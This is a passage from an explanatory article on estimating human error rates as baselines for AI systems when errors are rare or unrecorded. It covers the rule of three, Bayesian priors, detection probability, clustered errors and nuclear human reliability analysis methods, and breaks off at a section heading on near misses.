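# Comparing AI with humans on errors people almost never make

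## What is a human baseline, and why do some errors have none?

A human baseline is a measured rate at which a stated group of people makes a stated error under stated conditions. Researchers use these rates to judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system does a task better or worse than people. A teacher could calculate one for long division from old exam papers, but no comparable records exist for some of the stranger mistakes that AI systems make.

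One question in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test of questions that people find easy, shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Several models, from more than one company, fail to give the correct answer, four, although AI has helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known problems in mathematics. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that miscounted objects account for 23% of the wrong answers on the test. The way questions were selected doesn't show how often adults would miscount the same mugs. Reviewers admitted a question only if they judged that people could solve it easily, but "easily" might mean one wrong answer in fifty or one in fifty thousand. Nobody records such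 mistakes in everyday life either, because miscounting mugs harms nobody and the person who does it usually never finds out.

### What goes into an error rate

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities, meaning occasions on which the error could have happened. MeasuringU, a company that studies how people use software, gives the example of ten people attempting a task with five places to go wrong. That makes 50 opportunities, so five errors give a rate of 10%. Dividing by attempts instead gives one error for every two attempts. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know the denominator to interpret either.

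Measured human accuracy can depend heavily on the unit being scored. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008), a survey of research on human error by a business professor who studies spreadsheets, puts human accuracy at 99.5% to 99.8% for mechanical actions such as typing a word, 95% to 98% for sentences and formulas, and 0% for whole documents, since any document of some length contains a mistake. If each formula is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then a spreadsheet with N formulas contains at least one mistake with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Someone who gets 95% of formulas right therefore has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in a spreadsheet with ten formulas, and a 99.4% chance in one with a hundred.

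A baseline needs a definition of the error as well as a numerator and a denominator. For example, somebody has to decide whether a faint wisp over a mug counts as steam. When the error is a matter of opinion, such as whether a message is toxic, one judge is not enough. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* found that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that more than ten may be necessary.

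A human baseline also needs a reference human, the person researchers compare with the AI system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks as the system with the same instructions, response format and tools. That is a sensible choice for a broad test of cognitive ability, but it would work badly for driving, where the right comparison might be the average motorist, a sober motorist or a professional driver.

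### Three ways for a baseline to be missing

A human error rate may be missing because people almost never make the error, because they make it but nobody records it, or because nobody has ever treated it as a separate kind of error. All three cases look the same in a table, where the row is simply empty.

There seem to be some errors that people almost never make. A sober driver hardly ever brakes for a stop sign printed on an advertisement. Surgeons seldom operate on the wrong side of the body, an error that health authorities call a "never event" and regard as wholly preventable. Few secretaries would write minutes for a meeting that did not take place.

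Other errors may be common but go unrecorded. A motorist who passes a stopped school bus is caught only if the bus has a camera or a police officer is watching. A nurse who draws up the wrong dose, notices and throws the syringe away may not report it. When an analyst sends a manager a total that leaves out the last row, the manager will not add up the column again.

Some errors got a name only when machines began to make them. "Phantom braking", a hard stop for a nonexistent obstacle, is a familiar complaint about driver-assistance systems, but ordinary statistics on human drivers have no equivalent category. Doctors call it a hallucination when an AI note-taker adds a symptom the patient never mentioned, but they are more likely to blame haste or a bad memory when a tired colleague does the same. An employee who answers the same question differently on Monday and Thursday shows what testers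 of language models call inconsistency, but few managers would think to count it.

How to interpret a missing human error rate depends on why it is missing. If people almost never make the error, the rate is close to zero. If they make it but nobody records it, zero may be a serious underestimate. If the category does not exist, researchers have to define it before they can review human work for it, and their result may depend a good deal on how they word the definition.

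### Errors that never reach the record

Detection probability is the chance that an error, once made, enters the record. The number of errors that a record can be expected to contain is therefore

opportunities × error rate × detection probability.

Suppose the staff of one office have 10,000 chances to make a certain mistake, make it 1% of the time, and record 2% of their mistakes, which puts two in the record. The staff of another office make the mistake only twice in 10,000 chances and record it both times. Both records contain two mistakes, although the first office's error rate is fifty times higher. Nobody could discover this difference from the records alone, because each count reflects only the product of the error rate and the detection probability.

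Liability and insurance records have a low detection probability for harmless errors. An insurer opens a file when somebody asks for money, which people rarely do unless the error caused damage worth claiming for and a policy covered it. If a driver runs a red light at an empty junction, there is nothing to claim for, so the error goes unrecorded. If one drift out of lane in a thousand ends in a collision, and drivers report half of those collisions, the insurer's files hold one drift in two thousand. Such files can be a good guide to what errors cost, but they are a poor guide to how often people make them, especially when the errors usually do no harm. A robotaxi that records its whole journey could have a detection probability close to one for the same drift, so a table that sets its logs beside insurance claims could be comparing nearly all of the robotaxi's drifts with the small fraction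 of human drifts that led to a claim.

People cannot supply a missing baseline from memory, because they are unaware of most of the errors they make, which Panko calls "error blindness". They also miss many errors when they are looking for them. Proofreaders catch 85% to 95% of misspellings that do not form another word, but only about 70% of those that do, such as "love" for "live". *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) summarises nine experiments with more than a thousand participants, in which people who inspected spreadsheets found 60% of the errors on average. In a separate breakdown of 14 errors shown to experienced developers, three had detection rates below 10%, and no participant found all 14.

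An anecdote in the same paper shows that intuition about error rates can be badly wrong. The director of a study of drivers who press the wrong pedal worried that the slip would be too rare to measure, but the team found that it happened about once an hour. Panko retells this second-hand, without giving a sample size or defining a wrong press (it is unclear whether brushing the pedal counted), so the figure is weak evidence of the true rate. Still, an expert had thought a frequent error was very rare, and would presumably have kept thinking so without the study.

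### Why small tests of people miss rare errors

Where records of human errors are poor, researchers can give people the task and observe what they do. In *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 113 such baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They drew criteria from the literature on measurement and AI evaluation and applied them to each study. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly, although claims of "super-human" performance are common. They also turned the criteria into a checklist for later studies.

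*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for some of the same basic facts: how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. Under the standard, developers who have no human baseline should explain why a human comparison would not be appropriate or feasible, and give another point of reference, such as expert judgement.

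A well-documented baseline can still rest on a small sample. SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, has a human baseline of 83.7%, which its makers openly state comes from nine participants. That is enough to show that this group got roughly one question in six wrong, but too few people to establish whether humans outperform a model with a similar score. The makers have since struck out their claim that people beat every model, the best of which had scored 81.9%.

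Human baselines are much harder to measure for rare errors. Suppose one adult in a thousand gets a certain question wrong. The chance that at least one of n participants does so is 1 − 0.999^n, which is under 1% for nine people, about 10% for a hundred and 63% for a thousand. A small study will therefore probably find a perfect human score. Nine correct answers fit an error rate of one in a thousand almost as well as one in a million, but readers will take the perfect score to mean that people never make this mistake.

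Asking the same nine people repeatedly adds less information than asking new people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) asked participants the same simple questions about everyday cause and effect twice. A wrong answer the first time raised the likelihood of a wrong answer the second time by a factor of 3.84 (95% confidence interval 2.92 to 5.07). Such errors depend partly on the particular person and question, so a hundred answers from one participant provide less information about adults in general than one answer each from a hundred participants.

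### How reliable are people at routine tasks?

Many comparisons don't measure the human error rate because people seem so good at routine tasks that the rate is practically zero. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, tries to estimate it. The United States has around one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions. Similar arithmetic gives one in a billion for airline pilots. The essay contrasts this with a text-generation model that researchers had worked hard to make reliable, which reached about 99.997%, or one failure in some 33,000 outputs. The essay acknowledges that its estimates are rough but maintains that people are many orders of magnitude more reliable however the rates are calculated.

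One of its examples openly relies on a guess about what share of incidents get reported. McDonald's serves 70 million people a day, and about one news story a year reports an employee who shouted racial slurs at a customer. The example assumes, without measurement, that a tenth of such incidents reach the news, which gives a rate of one in 2.5 billion customers. If only one in ten thousand does, the rate is one in 2.5 million.

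Several commenters under the essay noticed a different weakness in the driving figure, which is that it divides deaths by decisions. Most bad decisions at the wheel do not kill anyone, because the driver corrects them with the next decision or the road leaves room for error. If Panko's pedal story is taken at face value and the average speed is 30 miles an hour, a hundred million miles take 3.3 million hours, with 3.3 million wrong presses for each death. People can slip all the time and still be extremely reliable at avoiding catastrophe. Some of that reliability comes from engineers, who have spent a century adapting roads, vehicles and procedures to human mistakes. One commenter added that tasks at which people were not reliable would not exist in their present form. Another replied that this hardly matters for the practical choice, because if AI systems cannot make use of the same surroundings,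 people remain the more reliable workers in them. That seems right for deciding whether to replace a worker, but it is no reason to count human slips as zero.

The commenters also disagreed about what counts as human unreliability and which humans to compare AI with. The essay's author thought a pilot who crashes on purpose should not count, and compared such an act to an AI system with the wrong goals. One reader wanted to judge self-driving cars against a rested, attentive driver. Another replied that if robots replace everyone, the right comparison is the average of all drivers, including drunk ones, but that a robotaxi mostly replaces a taxi driver, who is probably sober.

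Measured error rates for small, ordinary tasks are well above zero. Panko reports that people usually make one to five errors per hundred simple but nontrivial actions, such as calculating or writing a line of code. More than 6,000 code inspections in industry found errors in 1.9% of lines, and an AT&T study of 2.5 million lines found errors in 3.7%. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone got 3.9% of spreadsheet cells wrong. Panko's website, which collects such measurements, lists an error rate of about 1.5% for five-digit multiplication. Error rates stop falling appreciably after about six months on the job, and NASA's *Human Error, Skilled Performance, and Safety* notes that even the most skilled professionals sometimes make errors in familiar tasks.

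People also get easy questions wrong. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, changing a single word in a question noticeably raised or lowered the accuracy of both people and models.

These figures show that human errors on simple tasks are not rare, but they don't give the rate of any particular strange error because they count all mistakes together. In one of the spreadsheet experiments that Panko cites, 45% of the errors were errors of logic, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical slips such as pointing to the wrong cell. An AI system might match the 3.9% and still make mistakes that none of the 967 participants made. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to define the strange mistake and check each human error against that definition. If they found no matches, they would still have to work out how much they could conclude from that.

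## What can be concluded when no human error has been recorded?

A record without errors still sets an upper limit on the error rate, and the limit falls as the record gets longer. For example, if none of the 967 people in Panko's spreadsheet experiments made a strange mistake that an AI system makes, the share of people who would make it in such a task is probably below one in 320.

### The rule of three

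Suppose every opportunity carries the same probability p of an error, and errors occur independently of each other. The probability of getting through n opportunities without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three and usually credit it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), although Louis had written on the same problem in 1981. Any error rate above 3/n would produce a record with no errors less than one time in twenty.

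*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without a particular disaster. For smaller numbers, the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives it for small trials of new treatments. If nine people, the size of SimpleBench's group, all answer a question correctly, the exact limit is 28%, so more than a quarter of adults could still get the question wrong.

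Suppose an AI system makes 5 errors in 1 million opportunities, and records of people doing the same work show no errors in 200,000. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the human rate is 15 per million, three times the AI system's measured rate, so people could be better or worse than the AI system. If the human record covers 5 million opportunities instead, the limit drops to 0.6 per million, about an eighth of the AI system's rate.

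### How many miles without a death?

In the best-known use of this arithmetic, the machine is the one with no recorded errors. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. With the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as p, solving the same equation for n gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and Google's test fleet had driven roughly 1.3 million miles. Reported injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show the same for injuries.

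These distances are minimums because they assume no failures. If the cars did kill people, but 20% less often than human drivers, they would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Even that treats the human rate as fixed and known, which Kalra and Paddock admit is wrong. Many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. It was 1.20 in 2024, which would cut the 275 million miles to 250 million. In a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini defends the inference but points out that it assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Strictly speaking, a company that updates its software every month has to start counting again after each update or show that the update made no difference.

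The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its comparison with human drivers puts deaths and serious injuries in one category, so the total can't simply be set against Kalra and Paddock's figure. However, Waymo lists no crashes of this kind in three cities, and shows each as a 100% reduction. The rule of three gives very different limits for them:

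| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Human rate per million miles | Upper limit on Waymo's rate | Chance of no crashes at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 15% |

In Los Angeles, Waymo's rate of serious crashes is almost certainly well below the human rate. Its record of no serious crashes in Atlanta is very weak evidence on its own, because human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and would have had none 15% of the time by luck. Across all its cities, Waymo had about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. This is much stronger evidence than a 100% reduction in any single city.

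### How much does the prior matter?

Bayesian statisticians start with a prior, a distribution describing their beliefs about the error rate before they see the data, and then update it with the data. For yes-or-no events they often use a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). After r errors in n opportunities, the prior becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r), so a and b act like errors and successes from an imaginary earlier study.

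Two common priors are supposed to add as little information as possible. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and after a clean record its 95% limit is about 3/(n + 1), practically the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight close to 0 and 100%, and its limit is about 1.92/n. The example then looks like this, in errors per million:

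| Human record | Prior | Average estimate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 200,000 | Uniform | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 0 in 200,000 | Jeffreys | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| 0 in 5 million | Uniform | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0 in 5 million | Jeffreys | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With the uniform prior and the shorter record, the average estimate of the human error rate is 5 per million, the same as the AI system's rate, although no person has made an error. That figure comes entirely from the prior. The choice of prior would matter less if one or two human errors had been recorded. In this case, though, both priors lead to the same practical conclusion. The short record leaves the matter open, and the long one favours people.

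Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that neither prior is really neutral, because both give a 50% chance to error rates above one half, which nobody believes about a rare mistake. They rework an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The old agent caused 15 reactions per 10,000 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, and the Jeffreys prior about 1.1%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback instead choose a prior with the old agent's risk as its average and a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. Their upper limit is 0.11%, one-sixteenth of the rule-of-three limit from the same data.

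Using what is already known seems sensible, but this prior implies a roughly two-in-three chance, before anyone has received the new agent, that its risk is below one in a million. Few doctors would accept that about a substitute for a drug that harms 15 patients in 10,000. A prior can have a reasonable average and upper end and still be far too optimistic in between, and a clean record would not reveal the problem. For human baselines, it seems wise to try several priors and gather more data if the answers disagree.

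Winkler and colleagues are more convincing when they warn against using the upper limit as a cautious estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. If the test never gives false positives, she certainly had it. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate gives a probability of 1.8%, whereas Winkler and colleagues, drawing on medical advice, estimated 5.3%. The "cautious" limit made the illness look less likely than it was. In the same way, anyone who takes 15 per million as the human error rate will conclude that the AI system is three times as reliable as people, even though no human error was recorded.

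### Comparing two rates when one count is zero

In the example, the ratio of the AI rate to the human rate is 5 per million divided by zero, so it has no usable point estimate. Researchers sometimes give up here, which Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021) think is a mistake. In *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, they argue that if a study in which a treatment cuts a complication rate from 10% to 1% can provide strong evidence, a similar study in which the rate falls from 10% to 0% should not count as weaker. They recommend inverting the ratio so that zero is the numerator, and reporting a one-sided limit.

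Suppose an AI system made five errors and people made none. If their error rates were equal, the probability that any given error was the AI's would be the AI's share of all the opportunities for error. With 1 million AI opportunities and 200,000 human ones, that share is 1/1.2, and the probability that all five errors were the AI's is (1/1.2)^5 = 0.40. A result this likely under equal rates doesn't show who is more reliable. With 5 million human opportunities instead, the share is 1/6 and the probability is (1/6)^5 = 0.0001, which makes equal rates very hard to believe.

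The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the ratio. If the AI rate is R times the human rate, each error falls on the AI side with probability

q = R × A / (R × A + H)

where A and H are the numbers of AI and human opportunities. Setting q^5 = 0.05 gives q = 0.549, and therefore R = 1.22 × H/A. For the short human record, R is 0.24, which means people could be making the error four times as often as the AI system. For the long record R is 6.1. No one can say whether the AI system errs ten times or a thousand times as often as people, but with 95% confidence it errs at least six times as often.

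The human record must contain about 820,000 error-free opportunities before the lower limit passes one. If the AI rate were known to be exactly 5 per million, 600,000 would be enough. The other 220,000 or so are needed because the AI rate is estimated from only five errors. Kalra and Paddock set aside the same complication when they treated the human death rate as known.

Möller and Ahrenfeldt discuss another check, which counts one of the clean observations as an error. One error in 200,000 human opportunities would make the human rate 5 per million, equal to the AI rate. One error in 5 million would make it 0.2 per million, still 25 times lower. Software often fails on these problems, and bootstrapping, a popular technique, fails without warning. It estimates uncertainty by drawing repeated samples from the data, but every sample from a clean record is also clean, so the uncertainty appears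 to be zero.

The choice of method matters most in small studies. Möller and Ahrenfeldt compared two groups of 20 patients, one with no complications and the other with two. With most methods, the upper limit on the risk ratio was between 1.8 and 5.3. With ten times as many patients and the same percentages, the upper limits were between 0.15 and 0.37, all below 1, which indicates a real difference whichever method is used.

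### Correcting for errors that nobody recorded

A clean human record may also mean that errors occurred but weren't detected. If people err at rate p and each error is detected with probability d, recorded errors occur at a rate of p × d. When no errors are recorded in n opportunities, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 3/n on p × d, and therefore 3/(n × d) on p. This is the same bound that n × d opportunities would give if every error were detected.

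Suppose the human record in the example covers 5 million opportunities but captures only a tenth of errors. It is then equivalent to a complete record of 500,000 opportunities. The upper limit on the human rate rises from 0.6 to 6 per million, above the AI system's rate of 5. The probability that the AI system would make all five errors if the rates were equal rises from 0.0001 to (1/1.5)^5 = 0.13, and the lower limit on the ratio of the AI rate to the human rate falls from 6.1 to 0.61. For the original conclusion to hold at the 95% level, the record would have to capture at least 16% of human errors. This minimum is often more useful than a corrected error rate, because managers may have some idea whether their staff report one mistake in three or one in fifty.

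The usual correction divides the recorded count by the detection probability. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for injury crashes this way, using a national estimate that 32% of them never reach the police. It does not adjust for serious-injury crashes, or for airbag crashes, for which it has no estimate, and it notes that reporting may vary from place to place. Division does not work when no errors have been recorded, because the result is still zero. Instead, researchers have to multiply the number of opportunities for error by the detection probability. If that probability is uncertain, they can do the calculation with both the lowest and highest plausible values. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares crash types between driverless cars and human drivers, takes a similar approach to uncertainty about which crashes on either side count as reportable to the police.

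The problem gets worse when the AI system is checked more closely than people are. Drug researchers have long faced this. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) notes that studies using checklists and active monitoring find substantially more side effects than studies that wait for reports. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes how this can happen within a single trial. When a recognisable side effect reveals who is taking the drug, doctors watch those patients more carefully and record more problems in the drug group. A company that checks every output of its AI system but relies on employees to report their own mistakes creates the same bias. If the same reviewers check both kinds of work without knowing which is which, their probability of detecting an error should be similar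 for both and largely cancel out of the comparison.

A single detection probability can be misleading, because some people's errors may have no chance of entering the record. *Missing data as data* (Basiri and Brunsdon, 2022) gives the example of burglary figures from insurance companies. Some neighbourhoods show no burglaries because burglars stayed away, and others because the residents had no insurance. Uninsured households may also be less able to afford alarms, so the figures could lead researchers to underestimate how much alarms help. Statisticians can model this by adding a separate probability that a zero comes from exclusion, but the model needs some places with recorded burglaries. If every department in a company reports no errors, the model can't distinguish careful departments from ones that don't report their errors, so somebody has to inspect the work.

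### When the human data contain false errors

Human data can also show errors that people did not make, or made only because they were not trying. The answer key may be wrong, or a participant in an online test may click at random to finish sooner. These false positives create a noise floor, a rate below which real errors are very hard to detect. Suppose that 1% of answers to a question with four options are random clicks. Three quarters of those will be wrong, so the measured error rate will be at least 0.75%. If careful adults get the question wrong only once in 100,000 times, the measured rate will be about 750 times too high.

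Whether careless clicks belong in the baseline depends on the reference human. An employer deciding whether to replace staff who sometimes don't read the question may want to include them. A psychologist studying what people understand would probably leave them out. A wrong answer key is a simpler case, since the person who disagreed with it made no error.

When an error is very rare, false records of it can outnumber real cases even if the measurement is almost always right. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, show this for a newborn screening test. If the test gave no false positives, every positive result would mean illness, but one false positive per 13,000 healthy babies reduces that share to 4.9%. The same arithmetic applies to human baselines. If people make a mistake once in 250,000 answers, and the answer key marks one correct answer in 13,000 as wrong, about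 95% of the recorded mistakes will be false.

Noise of this kind usually makes AI systems and people look more alike. Hammad and colleagues note that random misclassification tends to hide real differences when it affects both groups equally. Suppose an AI system makes 5 errors per million and people make 0.2. If bad labels add 1,000 false errors per million to both, the measured rates become 1,005 and 1,000.2, and a 25-fold difference shrinks to half a percent. When the noise is only in the human data, as with careless clicks, the AI system may even appear more reliable than people. The best remedy is to recheck every apparent error by hand, which takes much less work than checking all the answers because there are few apparent errors.

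### How many people would have to be tested?

The rule-of-three equation can be solved for n, the number of error-free human trials needed to establish a limit. Showing with 95% confidence that people make an error less than once in 1,000 opportunities takes 2,995 such trials. A limit of 1 in 100,000 takes 299,572, or more than 800 hours of continuous answering at ten seconds per question. Higher limits take far fewer trials. Carter and Woolson needed only seven patients in the case of a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of those who take it. If all seven kept their hearing while also taking a protective treatment, researchers could say with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment was below 31%.

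After one error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take roughly 4,700 trials, and 1 in 100,000 about 470,000. Researchers who plan for exactly 2,995 trials can therefore show a rate below 1 in 1,000 only if nobody makes an error, which is likely only if the true rate is much lower. Even if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of no errors is only 74%.

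Noise can hide rare errors even in a large study. In 300,000 trials, a noise floor of 1 in 1,000 produces about 300 false errors, give or take 17. A true error rate of 1 in 100,000 adds only three, too few to stand out from that variation. Even if the researchers knew the noise rate exactly, they would need some 27 million trials for an even chance of detecting the real errors, so it is better to clean the data first. Testers can collect rare outputs from an AI model by running it repeatedly, but people get tired and have to be paid. Safety engineers sometimes avoid the expense by calculating a human error rate from the steps of a task, a method called human reliability analysis.

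### Errors that come from a few people

All these formulas assume that opportunities are independent, but for human errors they often aren't. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* showed this with its repeated questions. Suppose one person in a hundred has a habit that causes a certain error once in every 100 opportunities, and the other 99 never make it. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000, or 100 per million. If researchers test 200,000 people once each, they will almost certainly see the error, probably about 20 times.

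Now suppose they test 20 people 10,000 times each. The total is again 200,000 opportunities, but the chance that none of the 20 has the habit is 0.99^20, or 82%. Most such studies would therefore find no errors and report an upper limit of 15 per million, although the true rate is more than six times higher. The limit should be wrong at most 5% of the time, but here it would be wrong 82% of the time. It is safer to base the calculation on the number of people tested. If none of 20 people shows the habit, up to 14% of the population could have it.

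Basiri and Brunsdon say that the rule of three should use the effective sample size, meaning the size of a simple random sample that would give an equally accurate estimate. For repeated answers from the same people, statisticians usually divide the total number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of answers per person and r is the correlation between one person's answers. In this example r is about 0.01, but with 10,000 answers per person, 200,000 opportunities give an effective sample size of only about 2,000. The upper limit on the error rate becomes 1,500 per million, which is too high to be very useful, but the true rate is below it.

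AI errors can cluster as well. Copies of the same model share weaknesses, and one badly formatted document or faulty update may cause a series of failures. If all five AI errors in the example had a single cause, counting them as one event would be more accurate. If the AI and human error rates were equal, the probability that this one event would fall on the AI side is 1 in 6, even with 5 million human opportunities without a recorded error. For five separate errors, the probability that all would fall on the AI side is 1 in 7,776.

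## Can a human error rate be calculated instead of observed?

Few organisations can run 300,000 trials to measure one rare human error. Engineers and statisticians have instead found ways to calculate the rate from things that are easier to observe, such as the steps of a task, near misses, the overlap between two incomplete lists of errors, or the opinions of experts. Some of these methods can easily produce a figure of one in a million, but checking whether that figure is right is much harder.

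### Building a rate from the steps of a task

Human reliability analysis (HRA) developed in the nuclear industry, where regulators wanted to know how likely operators were to make a mistake in an accident that had never happened. Analysts split the task into steps, assign an error probability to each, adjust it for the working conditions and combine the results. The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983).

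Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use a simpler method called SPAR-H, which Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) explain in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*. The analyst first decides whether the task involves thinking, acting or both. Simple actions, such as pressing a button or turning a dial, start from an error probability of 0.001, and thinking has its own starting value. The analyst then rates eight conditions, including stress, training and the time available, and multiplies the starting value by a number for each condition that makes a real difference. If a complicated task leaves the crew short of time, the analyst should adjust for either the complexity or the time, to avoid counting the same difficulty twice.

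With several bad conditions the product can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H then uses

p = s × M / (s × (M − 1) + 1)

where s is the starting value and M is all the multipliers combined. For a starting value of 0.001 and a combined multiplier of 2,000, this gives 0.67 instead of 2.

In HEART, a British method from the 1980s, the analyst also judges how strongly each condition applies. If a severe shortage of time can multiply the error rate by 11, and the analyst judges the shortage to be 40% of the worst case, the multiplier is 1 + 0.4 × (11 − 1) = 5.

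Suppose a nurse takes the wrong vial from a drawer, doesn't notice when reading the label, and shows it to a colleague who doesn't notice either. An analyst starts with a probability of 0.001 for taking the wrong vial, multiplies it by 5 because the nurse is in a hurry and by 2 because the light is poor, and gets 0.01. Assume each of the two checks also fails 1% of the time. If the three failures are independent, the patient gets the wrong drug with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

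They are unlikely to be independent, because the nurse expects to see the right label and the colleague trusts the nurse. THERP deals with this by raising the probability that a step fails when the step before it has failed. If k is the probability that the step would fail on its own, the new probability is

a + (1 − a) × k

where a is the degree of dependence. THERP offers five values of a, which give very different answers for the nurse:

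| Dependence | Value of a | Chance that a check fails after an earlier failure | Wrong drugs per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | 1 |
| Low | 1/20 | 6% | 35 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 15% | 229 |
| High | 1/2 | 50.5% | 2,550 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10,000 |

If the steps are independent, doubling all three error probabilities raises the result from 1 to 8 per million. Keeping the original probabilities but assuming low dependence raises it from 1 to 35 per million. The choice of a, which sets the level of dependence, therefore matters more than the error probabilities that analysts estimate so carefully.

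Nobody documented a technical basis for THERP's values of *a*. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the handbook recommended revising these values, but that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. They estimated *a* from the mistakes of students who started up a simulated reactor. Professional operators made too few mistakes on the same simulator for their data to be useful. For the eight pairs of steps they list, their estimates of *a* were between 20% and 100%, always above THERP's "moderate" level.

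These estimates are preliminary because each depends on one or two occasions when a student failed both steps. They are also probably too high, because Yang and Park assumed that without dependence a student would fail the later step only once in a thousand times, although students failed the earlier steps in 6% to 33% of trials. If a later step was simply difficult, their formula would count nearly all the failures at it as dependence.

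Whaley and colleagues instead think that dependence between larger pieces of work comes from a mindset, such as a wrong idea of what has happened in the plant, and ends when operators learn something that corrects it. They therefore say analysts should assume independence unless they can explain the connection. The nurse's colleague might be an example of dependence, since Whaley and colleagues expect it when a checker knows and trusts the person being checked and doesn't use a form.

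They also suggest that analysts should not estimate the probability of a single error at less than 1 in 100,000. Below that level, failures that the analyst left out become more likely than the ones in the calculation. Their example is an operator having a fatal heart attack, which they put at about one in a million per hour for men in their forties. That rate would kill almost 1% of these men every year, which looks too high, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure because an analyst could leave out many other unlikely events.

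### How well did the predictions match real crews?

The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compared predictions from HRA with the performance of 14 licensed crews in a nuclear control-room simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts used various methods to estimate how likely the crews were to fail at particular actions. The crews did not know what emergencies to expect, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before seeing how the crews had performed.

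In one emergency, a tube burst in a steam generator, and the crew had to identify and isolate the damaged generator. All 14 crews succeeded when the instruments worked normally. When the radiation indicators also failed, seven of the 14 crews failed at the same action. A failure rate averaged over both situations would be too high for the first and too low for the second.

The teams' predictions for the same action in the burst-tube emergencies typically differed by a factor of about 100, even after the researchers excluded the highest and lowest. In emergencies where the generators lost their water supply, the factor was about 10. As a group, the teams ranked the hardest burst-tube actions in roughly the right order, but many were too optimistic about them. One team predicted a 2.5% chance of failure for an action at which every crew failed. The team had assumed that once the operators opened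 the right procedure, they no longer had to work out what was wrong.

Most teams made the opposite mistake when they estimated how one failure affects the next. They used THERP's rules, under which a first failure makes a second more likely, and their estimates were too pessimistic. Seven of ten crews started emergency cooling too late to stop the steam generators from drying out, but all seven then started it in time to prevent damage to the reactor core. By then the situation had changed, and the crews had new information to act on.

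No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low, so choosing a method known for caution does not guarantee a safe upper limit. The study could not test very small probabilities, because even when none of 14 crews failed, the 90% range for the true failure rate ran from about 1 in 10,000 to 13%. Its clearest evidence therefore concerns actions at which crews often failed. If analysts can disagree by a factor of 100 about failures that a simulator can reproduce, they are unlikely to be more accurate about failures nobody has seen.

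### Extrapolating from near misses

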